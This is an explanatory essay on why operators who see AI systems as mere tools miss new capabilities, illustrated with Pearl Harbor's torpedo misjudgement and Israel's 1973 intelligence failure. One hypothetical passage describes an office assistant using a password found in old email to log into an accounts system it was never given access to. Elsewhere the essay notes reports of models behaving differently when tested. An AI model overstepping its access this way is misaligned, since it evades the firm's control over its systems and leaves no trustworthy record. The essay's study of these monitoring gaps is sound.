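# Why operators miss new capabilities in AI systems they regard as tools

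## What it means to treat a system as a tool, and what can be missed

Most software does what its programmers wrote it to do, and its faults are departures from a specification. The developer of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead trains it on a great deal of text, trains it further to follow instructions, and then has to find out by experiment what it can do. Some abilities become apparent only after release, once customers have connected the model to their own files and programs. The people who run such a system commonly think of it as a tool, meaning a thing that does a stated job when somebody uses it. That idea may lead them to watch only that job. It is an open question whether this happens, and how much it matters compared with more ordinary causes such as missing records and lack of time. Intelligence services and hospitals faced versions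 of this question long before AI companies did.

### What a system can do and what anyone has seen it do

An operator is a person or organisation that develops, tests, deploys or runs a system and could act on what the system does. Both the company that trains a model and a small firm that rents the model to sort its post are operators.

A capability, or ability, is what a system can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it done. Nobody observes a capability directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a latent property that a tester infers from successes and failures. In the standard model, which the paper takes from the theory of mental testing, the probability that a system succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply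 the chance of success falls as tasks get harder, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and greater ability never lowers that chance.

Propensity is how often a system actually does something it is able to do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use the word a little more broadly, for any systematic tendency, such as risk aversion, and note that too much of a tendency can hurt performance as easily as too little. They therefore model the chance of success as the product of two logistic curves, which is high only when the tendency falls within a range that depends on the task. Suppose a system prefers red things and must pick the pot with more money in it. A slight preference is enough to make it fail if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but only a strong preference will if the blue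 pot holds $200. The system can compare the sums in both cases, so a test of its arithmetic would not predict the error. In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

Operators can mistake what a system can do for what it will do, or the reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that showing a system can complete a task is of little help in predicting when it will attempt it. Operators also learn little from a year of unremarkable behaviour about what the system could do if somebody asked differently.

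Asking differently is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out what a model can do through prompts, extra software or further training. The software is often a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. It cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version on certain tasks that require a series of actions. So a firm that buys a model, adds a scaffold and gives it access to company mailboxes has carried out a new round of elicitation, probably without thinking of it that way, on a combination that the developer may never have tested.

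Researchers call the resulting shortfall the evaluation gap. Tests before release sample particular tasks and may leave out the users, permissions and connected programs that determine what happens outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability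 or behaviour". None of this proves that any given system hides a dangerous ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that weak tests create only uncertainty.

Deployment-time capability monitoring means watching a system in use for abilities that testing before release did not show, and it may fill some of the gaps that testing leaves. But people have to decide what to watch, and they do so using a frame, which is the category and expectations through which they interpret what they see.

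### The argument over the word "tool"

In *Just a metatool?*, the educational technologist Dron defines a tool as, among other things, an object with a purpose that extends the capabilities of some actor, typically a person. Dron doubts that generative AI fits this definition. The tool frame is the narrower expectation that a system does only what its user directs, within its stated function. Public debate has mostly concerned whether a machine can act of its own accord. Whether it can do things outside its stated function gets less attention, though an unexpected ability would appear there.

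The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", and compared it to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Margaryan had already answered an earlier version of this claim in *AI is not an agent* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute. Margaryan argues that agents act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on themselves, which machines cannot currently do. Margaryan therefore objects to describing AI as a rival or a collaborator, because this credits it with agency it lacks and shifts the focus away from people, and argues that AI should be a tool under human control.

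Harari and Margaryan could both be right, because they address different questions. Harari's case rests on what AI systems do (they learn, change and make decisions), while Margaryan's rests on what kind of thing can act at all. A system without intentions may still take a step that nobody directed, and a security team that finds an unfamiliar program running on its network does not need to decide whether the program has intentions.

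Holden Karnofsky (2012) drew the distinction more technically in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a charity that worried about superhuman AI, written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to follow it. A tool in this sense calculates which action would maximise some quantity and displays the answer, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, and so leave the execution out, in practically all modern software. He expected that even a very general AI could run in "tool mode", and that it would be far safer that way. If such a system needed more data, it would explain what to collect and why, and would gather data itself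 only through a few simple actions that people had judged safe beforehand.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern accepts the distinction between tool and agent AIs but argues that commercial competition will erode it. If waiting for a person's approval takes up half the time of every decision, improving the machine can at most double the overall speed, and a competitor who removes the person will win. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of people and computers. The humans went from choosing moves to picking among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes. Gwern also argues that a system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult will learn and infer better than one that cannot, so even people who want only good answers will end up building agents.

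Gwern also argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they check its answers. This is a smaller point, but it matters more for monitoring. Karnofsky's tool is safe because somebody reads what it displays, and people tend to stop reading a display that is reliable. Karnofsky was also describing a property of a system's design, whereas the tool frame is an expectation people have about the system. An assistant that runs code and sends email executes as well as displays, so it is no longer a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but people can easily go on expecting it to behave like one.

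The fullest recent defence of something like the tool frame is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation. They still expect surprises. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) notes that AI companions and the delusions known as "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, and the original essay mentions developers who evidently did not foresee conversations with their chatbot lasting more than a few turns. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want controls placed where people use the system, through access limited to what a task requires, automatic cut-outs and monitoring.

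The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI is abnormal because it has emergent risks unknown even to its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mainly argued that governments should build society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it arises, before they restrict what companies may release. That may well be good policy, but it leaves largely open how an operator would learn of an unknown ability.

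### What speaks for the frame, and what is in doubt

The main advantage of treating an AI system as a tool is that it keeps responsibility with people. If an assistant deletes a client's records, people who see it as a tool will ask who deployed it and with what permissions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accordingly assigns primary responsibility for accidents to deployers and developers. Harari's talk centred on whether states will recognise AIs as legal persons, which would let firms shift blame to their software.

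Treating a system as a tool also has practical benefits. A stated function gives testers a standard and administrators a reason to refuse access the function does not need. *Do we have to train AI as a creature* (2026), by someone who runs workshops on digital wellbeing, adds that thinking of chatbots as tools helps people keep them from displacing friends and family. Describing systems as minds can also mislead. Sinha (2026) complains in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the terms people use for computational systems, including talk of rogue synthetic minds, distort understanding and misdirect public concern. An operator watching for scheming could mistake an ordinary configuration error for it.

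By contrast, the alignment researcher David Dalrymple believes that developers who train a model to present itself as just a tool are training it to lie, a view that *Do we have to train AI as a creature* quotes and disputes. When Dron asked ChatGPT, it described itself as a tool. Whether or not Dalrymple is right, that description is poor evidence of what the system can do, because training may have produced it.

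These merits do not depend on any belief about the limits of a system's abilities. Calling a system a tool can be a statement about who answers for the consequences or a prediction about what the system will do, and only the prediction is in doubt. The law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite even though dogs do things they were not told to do.

The hypothesis is that regarding a system as a tool determines what operators measure, so they either don't measure abilities outside its stated function or explain them away. Narayanan and Kapoor's definitions of auditing and monitoring show how this could happen even to careful operators. They describe auditing as assessing how well a system fulfils its stated goals, and monitoring as catching divergence from expected behaviour. Both depend on a goal or expectation set beforehand. A system that does its stated job well and also does something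 else will pass the audit, and it will escape monitoring too unless the expectation happens to cover the additional behaviour.

The hypothesis could be false. Operators might miss new abilities just as often when they think of the system as an agent, or they might miss them for unrelated reasons, such as because nobody kept records, there were too many alarms, one office withheld facts from another, or somebody preferred not to know. Experiments that change only a system's label can partly isolate the label's effect. In real cases the causes are mixed, so it helps to ask where information failed to get through.

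### Four steps from a signal to a response

A signal is an observation that would point to a new ability if somebody read it correctly. A person or a program must record it, and then people must notice it, interpret it as a new ability, and have the power to act on it and do so. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 per cent of signals (0.8⁴) would lead to action. But the steps are probably not independent. If one frame, such as regarding the system as a tool, affects several steps, an operator who fixes the record-keeping may still lose the signal at the next step for the same reason.

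A hypothetical firm of forty people manages rented flats and buys an office assistant to summarise email and prepare notes for meetings. The vendor built the assistant on a general language model and gave it access to the firm's mailboxes and the ability to run short scripts, which it needs to convert attachments. A manager asks for a note on overdue rents. The figures are in the accounts system, which nobody has connected to the assistant. The assistant searches the mailboxes, finds a two-year-old message in which the bookkeeper sent her password to a colleague, writes a script that logs in and downloads the ledger, and puts a correct table into the note.

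Evidence of a new capability may be lost before anyone could see it. The firm keeps each request and finished note because it needs them to judge a summariser, but it doesn't keep the script after it runs. The accounts system records the login under the bookkeeper's name. If the firm later carries out a retrospective review, searching its old records for something it has since learned to look for, it will find only what looks like the bookkeeper logging in.

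Suppose instead that the firm keeps every script. Somebody still has to notice this one among the thousands that convert attachments. The dashboard tracks the number of notes, response times and complaints, and each Friday an employee checks ten notes for accuracy. The note on overdue rents would get full marks for accuracy and count as a success on the firm's other measures, so people who look into failures would have no reason to examine its script.

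The IT administrator might instead notice the login, because the bookkeeper was on leave that day. She then has to work out what happened, a process that organisational researchers call sensemaking. The bookkeeper may have worked from her holiday, a colleague may have borrowed the password, or an intruder may have stolen it. She doesn't consider the assistant, because she thinks of it as a tool for reading email. Even when she traces the login to the assistant's server, a faulty connection between two programs seems more likely to her than an email summariser looking for passwords. She resets the password and closes the ticket as a bug. The reset makes sense under any of these explanations, and it stops the logins, so it seems to confirm whichever one she believes.

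She could have tested the theories in an afternoon by copying the mailbox, planting the password to another unconnected system in the copy, and asking twenty times for figures that only that system holds. A single success would show that the AI had the ability, and the number of successes would give a rough first estimate of how likely it was to use it under those conditions.

Suppose she runs this test, the assistant gets in seven times out of twenty, and she reports it. The office manager, who holds the contract, likes the notes and has no authority over passwords. The vendor's support desk asks whether the customer has suffered a loss. A director reads that the summariser found the rent figures by itself and asks if it could do the service charges too. Everyone now understands correctly what the assistant can do, but the script facility stays on because nobody is responsible for switching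 it off.

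## The torpedoes at Pearl Harbor, 1941

Like the firm with the office assistant, the US Navy received a correct warning in 1941 and did not act on it. The warning was about how deep water must be for an aircraft to drop a torpedo into it. On 7 December Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and 2,403 Americans died. A Navy Court of Inquiry found in its 1944 report that torpedoes dropped by aircraft did the most damage to the ships (reprinted in Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, 1946). Senior officers knew the weapon but had ruled out the possibility that it could work in a harbour about 45 feet deep.

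The U.S. Navy was the target of these torpedoes, not their operator, so it could not test them, and Japan kept their development secret. But American officers recorded what they believed such weapons could do, with figures and dates, and later inquiries published their letters. Readers can therefore check whether the officers acted differently because their beliefs had changed.

### The 75-foot rule

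A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges deep before it climbs back to the depth at which it travels to its target. In the open sea, Japanese torpedoes plunged about 150 feet, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015). If the water is shallower than the plunge, the torpedo hits the bottom and may stick there, so a shallow harbour seems to protect its ships without other defences.

The US Navy had foreseen a torpedo attack on its fleet at Pearl Harbor and ranked it high among the dangers there. In November 1940 British naval aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships at anchor in the harbour of Taranto. Within two weeks Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations and the Navy's senior officer, wrote that the raid had added to his worry about the fleet in Hawaii, in a letter quoted in the congressional committee's report, *Pearl Harbor Attack*. In January 1941 the Secretary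 of the Navy listed six dangers to the fleet there and put torpedo planes second, behind bombers.

On 15 February Stark sent guidance to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who had taken command of the Pacific Fleet two weeks earlier. The letter survives in the record of a wartime investigation as the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). Stark wrote that officers could assume a successful torpedo drop needed at least 75 feet of water, and that 150 feet was desirable. He concluded that the shallow water at Pearl Harbor "limits the need" for anti-torpedo nets, which hang in the water around moored ships. He added that the British had dropped their torpedoes in 84 to 90 feet at Taranto, so the November raid that had alarmed him was consistent with the 75-foot minimum.

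The same letter included a fact that fitted it less well, that the French battleship *Richelieu* lay at Dakar behind double nets in water Stark called very shallow. British aircraft had attacked her with torpedoes in July 1940, and the chart showed only 42 feet where they dropped them, less than the depth of Pearl Harbor. Admiral James Richardson, Kimmel's predecessor, gave that figure in his memoirs. He had told Stark in November 1940 that nets were unnecessary, and he came to think that an independent investigation might have found the attack at Dakar.

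In a one-sentence reply on 12 March, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor*, Kimmel (1941) recommended, in view of what Stark had written, that the Navy send no nets until somebody had developed a light one that crews could lay quickly. Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, replied on 20 March that he did not recommend nets either, partly because the harbour was 45 feet deep.

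### The correction of June 1941

Four months after the first letter the Navy withdrew its rule. On 13 June Admiral Royal Ingersoll, signing for Stark's office, wrote to fifteen naval districts and sent Kimmel's command a copy. The letter is the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). Recent American and British torpedoes, he reported, had in some cases made initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet and then run well. Nobody could therefore assume that a large ship at anchor was safe, provided that an attacker had room to approach and the torpedo had enough distance to arm itself. He also revised the account of Taranto. Most of the drops had been in 78 to 90 feet, but several might have been in 66 to 72. (The museum puts the range at 60 to 75 feet.)

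Ingersoll then softened the warning by writing that attackers would take depth into account and that an attack was "much more likely" in 60 feet of water or more. Pearl Harbor was 45 feet deep. He did not give a minimum depth for a successful drop, so an officer in Hawaii could reasonably have read the letter as a warning about other harbours.

The defences did not change. The Court of Inquiry noted that the June letter did not change the Navy's February view of nets at Pearl Harbor, and Ingersoll did not ask anyone for a new recommendation. An anti-torpedo net closed the harbour entrance to vessels, but aircraft could fly over it. It stood open from 4:58 to 8:40 on the morning of the attack, according to extracts from an early official inquiry in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. No nets hung around the battleships.

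The Navy had other reasons besides depth to reject nets. Stark had described the existing type as very expensive and extremely heavy, with moorings that took up about 200 yards of space, in a crowded harbour that ships had to be able to leave at short notice. The Navy also rejected barrage balloons, because they would hamper American aircraft, and smoke, because the wind would disperse it. A commander who fully believed the June letter might still have refused the nets on offer, so their absence is weak evidence of what Kimmel believed about torpedoes in December. It is better evidence that nobody reopened the question. In February the Navy had weighed the drawbacks of nets against a danger it thought small, and it did not repeat that assessment in June, when it had reason to think the danger was larger.

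### How Japan reduced the plunge

For most of 1941, Japan could not have carried out the torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor. In naval exercises in 1939, its torpedoes ran into the mud of Saeki Bay. The officer Fumio Aiko noted at the time that several harbours of interest, including Pearl Harbor, averaged 50 to 80 feet deep, and engineers at the Yokosuka arsenal spent two years on the problem. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum gives a reconstruction of what happened next.

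The first remedy was to fly lower and slower. In the summer of 1941 crews practised over Kagoshima Bay at heights down to 33 feet and speeds down to 100 knots, with wheels and flaps lowered to keep the aircraft slow without stalling. The bay was much deeper than Pearl Harbor, so they caught the torpedoes in nets to measure how far each had plunged. The torpedoes still plunged about 66 feet, twice what the plan allowed.

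The remaining problem was roll. A torpedo has horizontal rudders at its tail, and turning them up as it enters the water lifts the nose and shortens the dive. This works only if the torpedo is upright. If it has rolled 45 degrees, part of the force pushes it off course, and if it has turned upside down, the rudders drive it deeper. The engineers solved this with a pair of small fins on the sides. A gyroscope moved the fins in opposite directions, like the ailerons on a wing, until the torpedo was level. The metal fins were too small to do much in air, so the engineers fitted them with wooden covers that had thirty times the area and broke off on hitting the water. The museum's author could not determine whether the whole mechanism was new in 1941 or only the covers.

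In test drops in September, the torpedoes plunged to about 39 feet, shallower than before. When the attack force tried the new torpedoes around the beginning of November, most went no deeper than 33 feet, and pilots could now release them from 66 feet at 160 knots. In a last trial, one crew from each third of the proficiency ranking dropped a torpedo. The two better crews succeeded, but the weakest crew's torpedo hit the mud. Only 50 of the modified torpedoes were ready when the fleet left for its assembly point, so the carrier *Akagi* stayed behind for the rest. It rejoined the others two days before the fleet sailed for Hawaii.

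| Date | What the figure describes | Feet | Against the harbour's 45 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | Stark's desirable depth for a drop | 150 | 105 deeper |
| February 1941 | Stark's minimum depth for a drop | 75 | 30 deeper |
| June 1941 | Ingersoll's depth above which attack was "much more likely" | 60 | 15 deeper |
| Summer 1941 | Japanese plunge with low, slow flying | about 66 | 21 deeper |
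| September 1941 | Japanese plunge with roll control | about 39 | 6 shallower |
| Early November 1941 | Japanese plunge in most drops by the attack force | about 33 | 12 shallower |

Ingersoll gave his warning months before the ability existed. The torpedo itself was an established model, and an attachment and a great deal of practice made it usable in shallow water, just as a scaffold can give an AI model a new ability. Even an accurate judgement of the torpedo alone would have missed this. The British had used a different method in shallow water, with a wire that ran from a drum on the aircraft to the torpedo's nose and held the nose up as the torpedo fell.

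American officers still misunderstood the device after they had recovered pieces of it. They found large wooden fins on the tail and thought these were the secret, and Kimmel praised them as such before Congress. Japan had been using such fins since about 1937 to stop its torpedoes wobbling in the air.

### Signals and noise

The best-known explanation of the surprise is in the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She uses "signals" for clues to the danger that actually arrives, and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them. After the event, people can pick out the signals easily because they know which danger was real. Before the attack, reports also pointed to a Japanese advance southwards or into Siberia, the relevant pieces were scattered among government agencies, and secrecy and bureaucracy held some of them back.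 Wohlstetter concluded that the failure to form an accurate picture of Japanese intentions and capabilities "was not for want of the relevant materials", as quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*.

Parts of the story fit this very well. At 7:15 on the morning of the attack, a radar station called the Army's information centre to report a large number of aircraft to the north. The only officer there had heard that American B-17 bombers were on their way from California, assumed these were the planes, and did nothing. The B-17s arrived during the attack. In the months before, Washington had learned from decoded messages that Japanese agents in Hawaii had orders to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour. *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review, records that Washington did not tell Kimmel.

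The torpedo letters fit this explanation less well. The June letter was a plain statement on a single subject, and Ingersoll sent it to the officers responsible for the harbours. No competing reports obscured it, though its own remark about 60 feet arguably did. The book's foreword blames a "poverty of expectations", but the Navy had expected torpedo planes in January and then dismissed the threat on the basis of a number. There also seem to have been no signals about the decisive modification to separate from the noise. The Court of Inquiry described how the Japanese authorities watched the American naval attaché in Tokyo, who had to report to them before any trip outside the city.

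Later historians have made this last point against Wohlstetter more generally. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, argued in 1991 that American intelligence had lacked data and had not simply failed to analyse it, since no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Remember Pearl Harbor* adds that Americans had been intercepting Tokyo's exchanges with its military and naval attachés since mid-1940 but could not read the ciphers until 1943. Those unread messages were records of a sort, but they could not have helped anyone in 1941. In a 2013 study of the CIA, Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn refine Wohlstetter's account more than they dispute it, arguing that whether analysts treat something as signal or noise depends on their organisation's culture and identity.

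Kahn and Wohlstetter are each partly right about the torpedoes. Kahn's argument holds for the gyroscope and the fins, which the Navy knew nothing about. Wohlstetter's holds for the general danger, since the attack at Dakar and Ingersoll's letter were available to the Navy before the end of the summer.

### Judging Japan by American torpedoes

Intelligence analysts call the habit of judging another party by oneself "mirror-imaging". Richardson described doing this with torpedoes. After Taranto, his staff considered what American torpedoes could do and found that they dived too deep for Pearl Harbor, but had no information about Japanese ones. He later called it an error to have assumed that Japanese torpedoes had the same limits.

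American torpedoes were a poor guide to what Japanese torpedoes could do. Squadrons dropped the early Mark 13, the Navy's air-launched model, only from about 50 feet and at no more than 110 knots. The naval historian Samuel Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that practice drops were extremely rare before the war because torpedoes were expensive and scarce. Japan fired its torpedoes freely in exercises and corrected the faults it found. With so little practice, the US Navy knew little about the limits of its own weapon and even less about what a navy that practised more could achieve.

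Cox also writes that in 1940 an informant gave the naval attaché in Tokyo details of the Type 93, a ship-launched Japanese torpedo that surpassed every other known torpedo in speed, range and warhead. Naval intelligence passed on the report and described its source as impeccable. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, dismissed the report because it believed that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than America's and that the compressed oxygen the Type 93 used was too dangerous. The Type 93 played no part at Pearl Harbor, but it is a clearer case because a correct report reached the experts and they rejected it based on what they thought Japan could do.

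Mirror-imaging explains the February estimate better than it explains what followed. Ingersoll also reasoned from American and British torpedoes, but because those had improved, the same reasoning led him to issue a warning. Something else must explain why nothing changed over the next six months.

One possible explanation is that the American commanders didn't expect Japan to attack. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, they judged Japan by its presumed intentions and not by its capabilities. The Court of Inquiry's findings support this for bombing. Kimmel and his advisers accepted that Japan could deliver a surprise bombing attack over a long distance, but reasoned that it would not make the mistake of uniting the American public against it. In the terms used for AI systems, they accepted that Japan had the capability but doubted its propensity to use it. If they thought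 an attack unlikely, the depth at which Japan's torpedoes would work can't have seemed urgent.

### Where the warning stopped

The first of the four steps from a signal to a response failed for the Japanese modification. The trials took place in Japanese waters, and no American recorded them. The Court of Inquiry therefore classed the torpedo with secret weapons, which give their inventor an advantage until somebody finds a defence. It also stated that the best experts in America and Britain had considered such an attack impracticable until Japan carried it out. That statement is hard to reconcile with the June letter, which the court summarised in the same finding.

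The more general signal, that 75 feet was no longer a safe limit, got much further. Navy staff noticed and recorded the new results, and Ingersoll interpreted them correctly in the second paragraph of his letter, but his third paragraph made Pearl Harbor look like one of the safer places. The warning was lost somewhere between his interpretation and a decision. Hindsight makes it easy to overstate how avoidable this was, but the letter does show a gap in procedure. Ingersoll didn't ask for a reply to his correction, whereas Stark had asked for Kimmel's comments and recommendations in February and received them within a month.

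## Israel's warnings before the attacks of 1973 and 2023

Israeli intelligence had much more evidence before the two worst surprise attacks in Israel's history than the US Navy, which had no way of learning about Japan's new torpedo fins. On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in territory that Israel had occupied since 1967. On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed the Gaza Strip, crossed into southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli officers had watched the enemy armies assemble before the 1973 attack, and they had held a copy of the 2023 attack plan for more than a year. Both times the army's Military Intelligence Directorate thought an attack was unlikely, partly because of what it believed the enemy could do.

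### The Concept

After the 1973 war a state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the surprise first of all on the directorate's "obdurate adherence" to a theory usually known in English as the Concept. Israel had destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and the theory held that Egypt would not start another war until it had enough aircraft to strike deep inside Israel, above all at the main airfields, and so keep Israel from controlling the sky. It also held that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not have the aircraft, so by this reasoning neither country would start a war. An officer who accepted each step could judge the danger on both fronts by watching Egypt's air force.

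In April 1973 the director of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government that Egypt knew it was the weaker side and that the likelihood of its opening fire in May was "very small". INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, quotes the minutes. No war broke out in May, which probably strengthened confidence in the Concept, although Egypt could have had many reasons to wait.

The directorate was right about the aircraft but wrong to think that Egypt needed them. As Doran explains, President Anwar Sadat had concluded from earlier defeats that Egypt could not beat Israel on the battlefield, and he devised a strategy that combined military and political means. The Egyptian army would cross the Suez Canal, seize a strip of land on the far bank and hold it while Sadat pressed for a settlement. Egypt could do this without destroying the Israeli air force, because Soviet-made anti-aircraft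 missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal could keep Israeli aircraft away from the strip.

Israel had already encountered these missiles, which foiled sorties by its F-4 aircraft in the summer of 1970, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. The directorate therefore knew of the weapon that would make its condition irrelevant, but it was asking whether Egypt could win a general war, and the missiles mattered less to that question. The Concept did not cover Egypt's ability to fight a limited war.

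The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* describes the Concept not as a dogma but as an ordinary working assumption, of the kind anyone choosing between alternatives has to make. It was better than many such assumptions because it specified that the arrival of new aircraft in Egypt would refute it. But officers who waited for the aircraft had a reason to discount all other evidence, including an army massing on the canal.

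### An exercise on the canal

On 1 October 1973 the Egyptian army began what it presented as a military exercise. The Agranat Commission found that the deployment on the two fronts was unprecedented in its size and its orientation towards the front lines. The directorate explained the Egyptian deployment as an exercise like those held there before and the Syrian one as defensive. On 1 and 3 October, an intelligence lieutenant in Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Egyptian front, gave his superior documents pointing to preparations for war. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* treats these documents as an example of the evidence that officers ignored because of the directorate's assumption.

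The directorate began to lose confidence only on the morning of Friday 5 October, and even then it described the probability of war in its summary as "low" and "lower than low". At about 4:30 on Saturday morning, Zeira reported that war would begin at 18:00 that day, but it began at about 14:00.

Egyptian deception explains part of this. Two days before the attack, at least 93 per cent of Egypt's officers did not know it was coming, according to testimony to the commission reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. An Israeli listening to most of these officers would have heard people who believed they were on an exercise. From across the canal, an exercise looks much like an attack disguised as one, so Israel could not tell from the arrival of more troops which it was.

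Egypt's deception helps explain why the directorate misread the troops, but not why it was so confident. If the troops would have looked the same whether or not Egypt planned to attack, their presence was no evidence against war. The directorate must have based its estimate that the probability of war was "lower than low" on something else, most likely the Concept. To learn more, it needed to hear the few Egyptians who knew the truth.

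### The listening devices

Before the 1973 war, Israel had "special means of collection" that remain classified but were probably listening devices hidden in Egypt. They could pick up telephone and cable traffic and even conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), which summarises the work of Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa. Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan were certain that the devices would alert them to any Arab move.

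A few months before the war, one of the devices accidentally fell into Egyptian hands. To protect the others, from June 1973 the directorate switched them on only for maintenance tests, which lasted a few hours and took place every few weeks. Only Zeira could authorise further use (Israel Hayom, *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*). Menachem Digli, head of the intelligence corps' collection department, repeatedly asked for permission to activate them. Zeira refused every time, according to declassified testimony described in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*.

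Historians dispute what Zeira told his superiors. Bar-Joseph's article *The "Special Means of Collection" (2013)* identifies a breakdown in communication over whether the devices were working and calls it the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. His harsher charge, which appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, is that Zeira deliberately misled both Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, into believing that the devices were on. Elazar had asked Zeira about them four or five days before the war. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, treats deliberate deception as an open question, and the title hints that Dayan had more to do with the decision than Bar-Joseph's account allows. Raz also asks how likely the devices were to have given a warning, which depended on whose rooms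 they were in, because so few Egyptian officers knew of the planned attack.

Elazar's mistaken belief that the devices were on would have mattered even if they were less reliable than he thought. Suppose he put the chance of war at one in ten and expected working devices to detect preparations nine times out of ten. If they were on and picked up nothing, he could reasonably lower his estimate to about one in a hundred, but if they were off, he had learned nothing and should have kept it at one in ten. A commander who wrongly believes a monitoring system is running is worse off than one who has no such system, because he treats the lack of a warning as evidence that no attack is coming.

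The claim that the Concept kept the devices off rests partly on inference. The Agranat Commission made the connection in general terms. It attributed Zeira's "exaggerated caution" to the directorate's reading of the deployment, and criticised him for not taking "additional measures" that might have revealed important information. Its 1974 text does not identify the measures, and the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report* records that even the 1995 release of the full report excluded intelligence matters. The devices fit the description well. Zeira also had a reason for caution unrelated to the Concept, because Israel might have lost the whole system if it were exposed again. But whether that risk was worth taking depended on how likely war seemed, so a low estimate of the danger would have made his caution look sensible.

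### Blame beyond the Concept

The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research, Arye Shalev, from their posts. It described Zeira as self-confident and ready to act as the final arbiter in intelligence matters. But he had been in the job for only a year, and his department already held the theory he adopted. Shalev, who had run research since 1967, testified that he had re-examined the Concept from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations in the department's documents had never departed from it. Replacing Zeira alone might have got the devices switched on, but it would probably not have changed the estimate.

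The army could have done much to prepare without a change in the intelligence estimate. The commission concluded that, on the information he already had, Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up of the reserves a week before the war and an extensive one on the Friday, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. He relied instead on Zeira's assurance that intelligence would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The army had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts on their own. The directorate was also the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so ministers who doubted its estimate had no other to compare it with.

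Kipnis (2023) offers a political explanation. Early in 1973, Sadat's diplomacy forced Israel's leaders to choose between secret peace negotiations, along lines proposed by the American official Henry Kissinger, and waiting for Egypt and Syria to start a war in the second half of the year. They refused to negotiate. If Kipnis is right, some of them knew that war might come, and the Concept explains less about the politicians than Israelis have generally supposed. But it still explains well why the directorate, which could see the two armies, called war improbable the day before it began.

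### Jericho Wall

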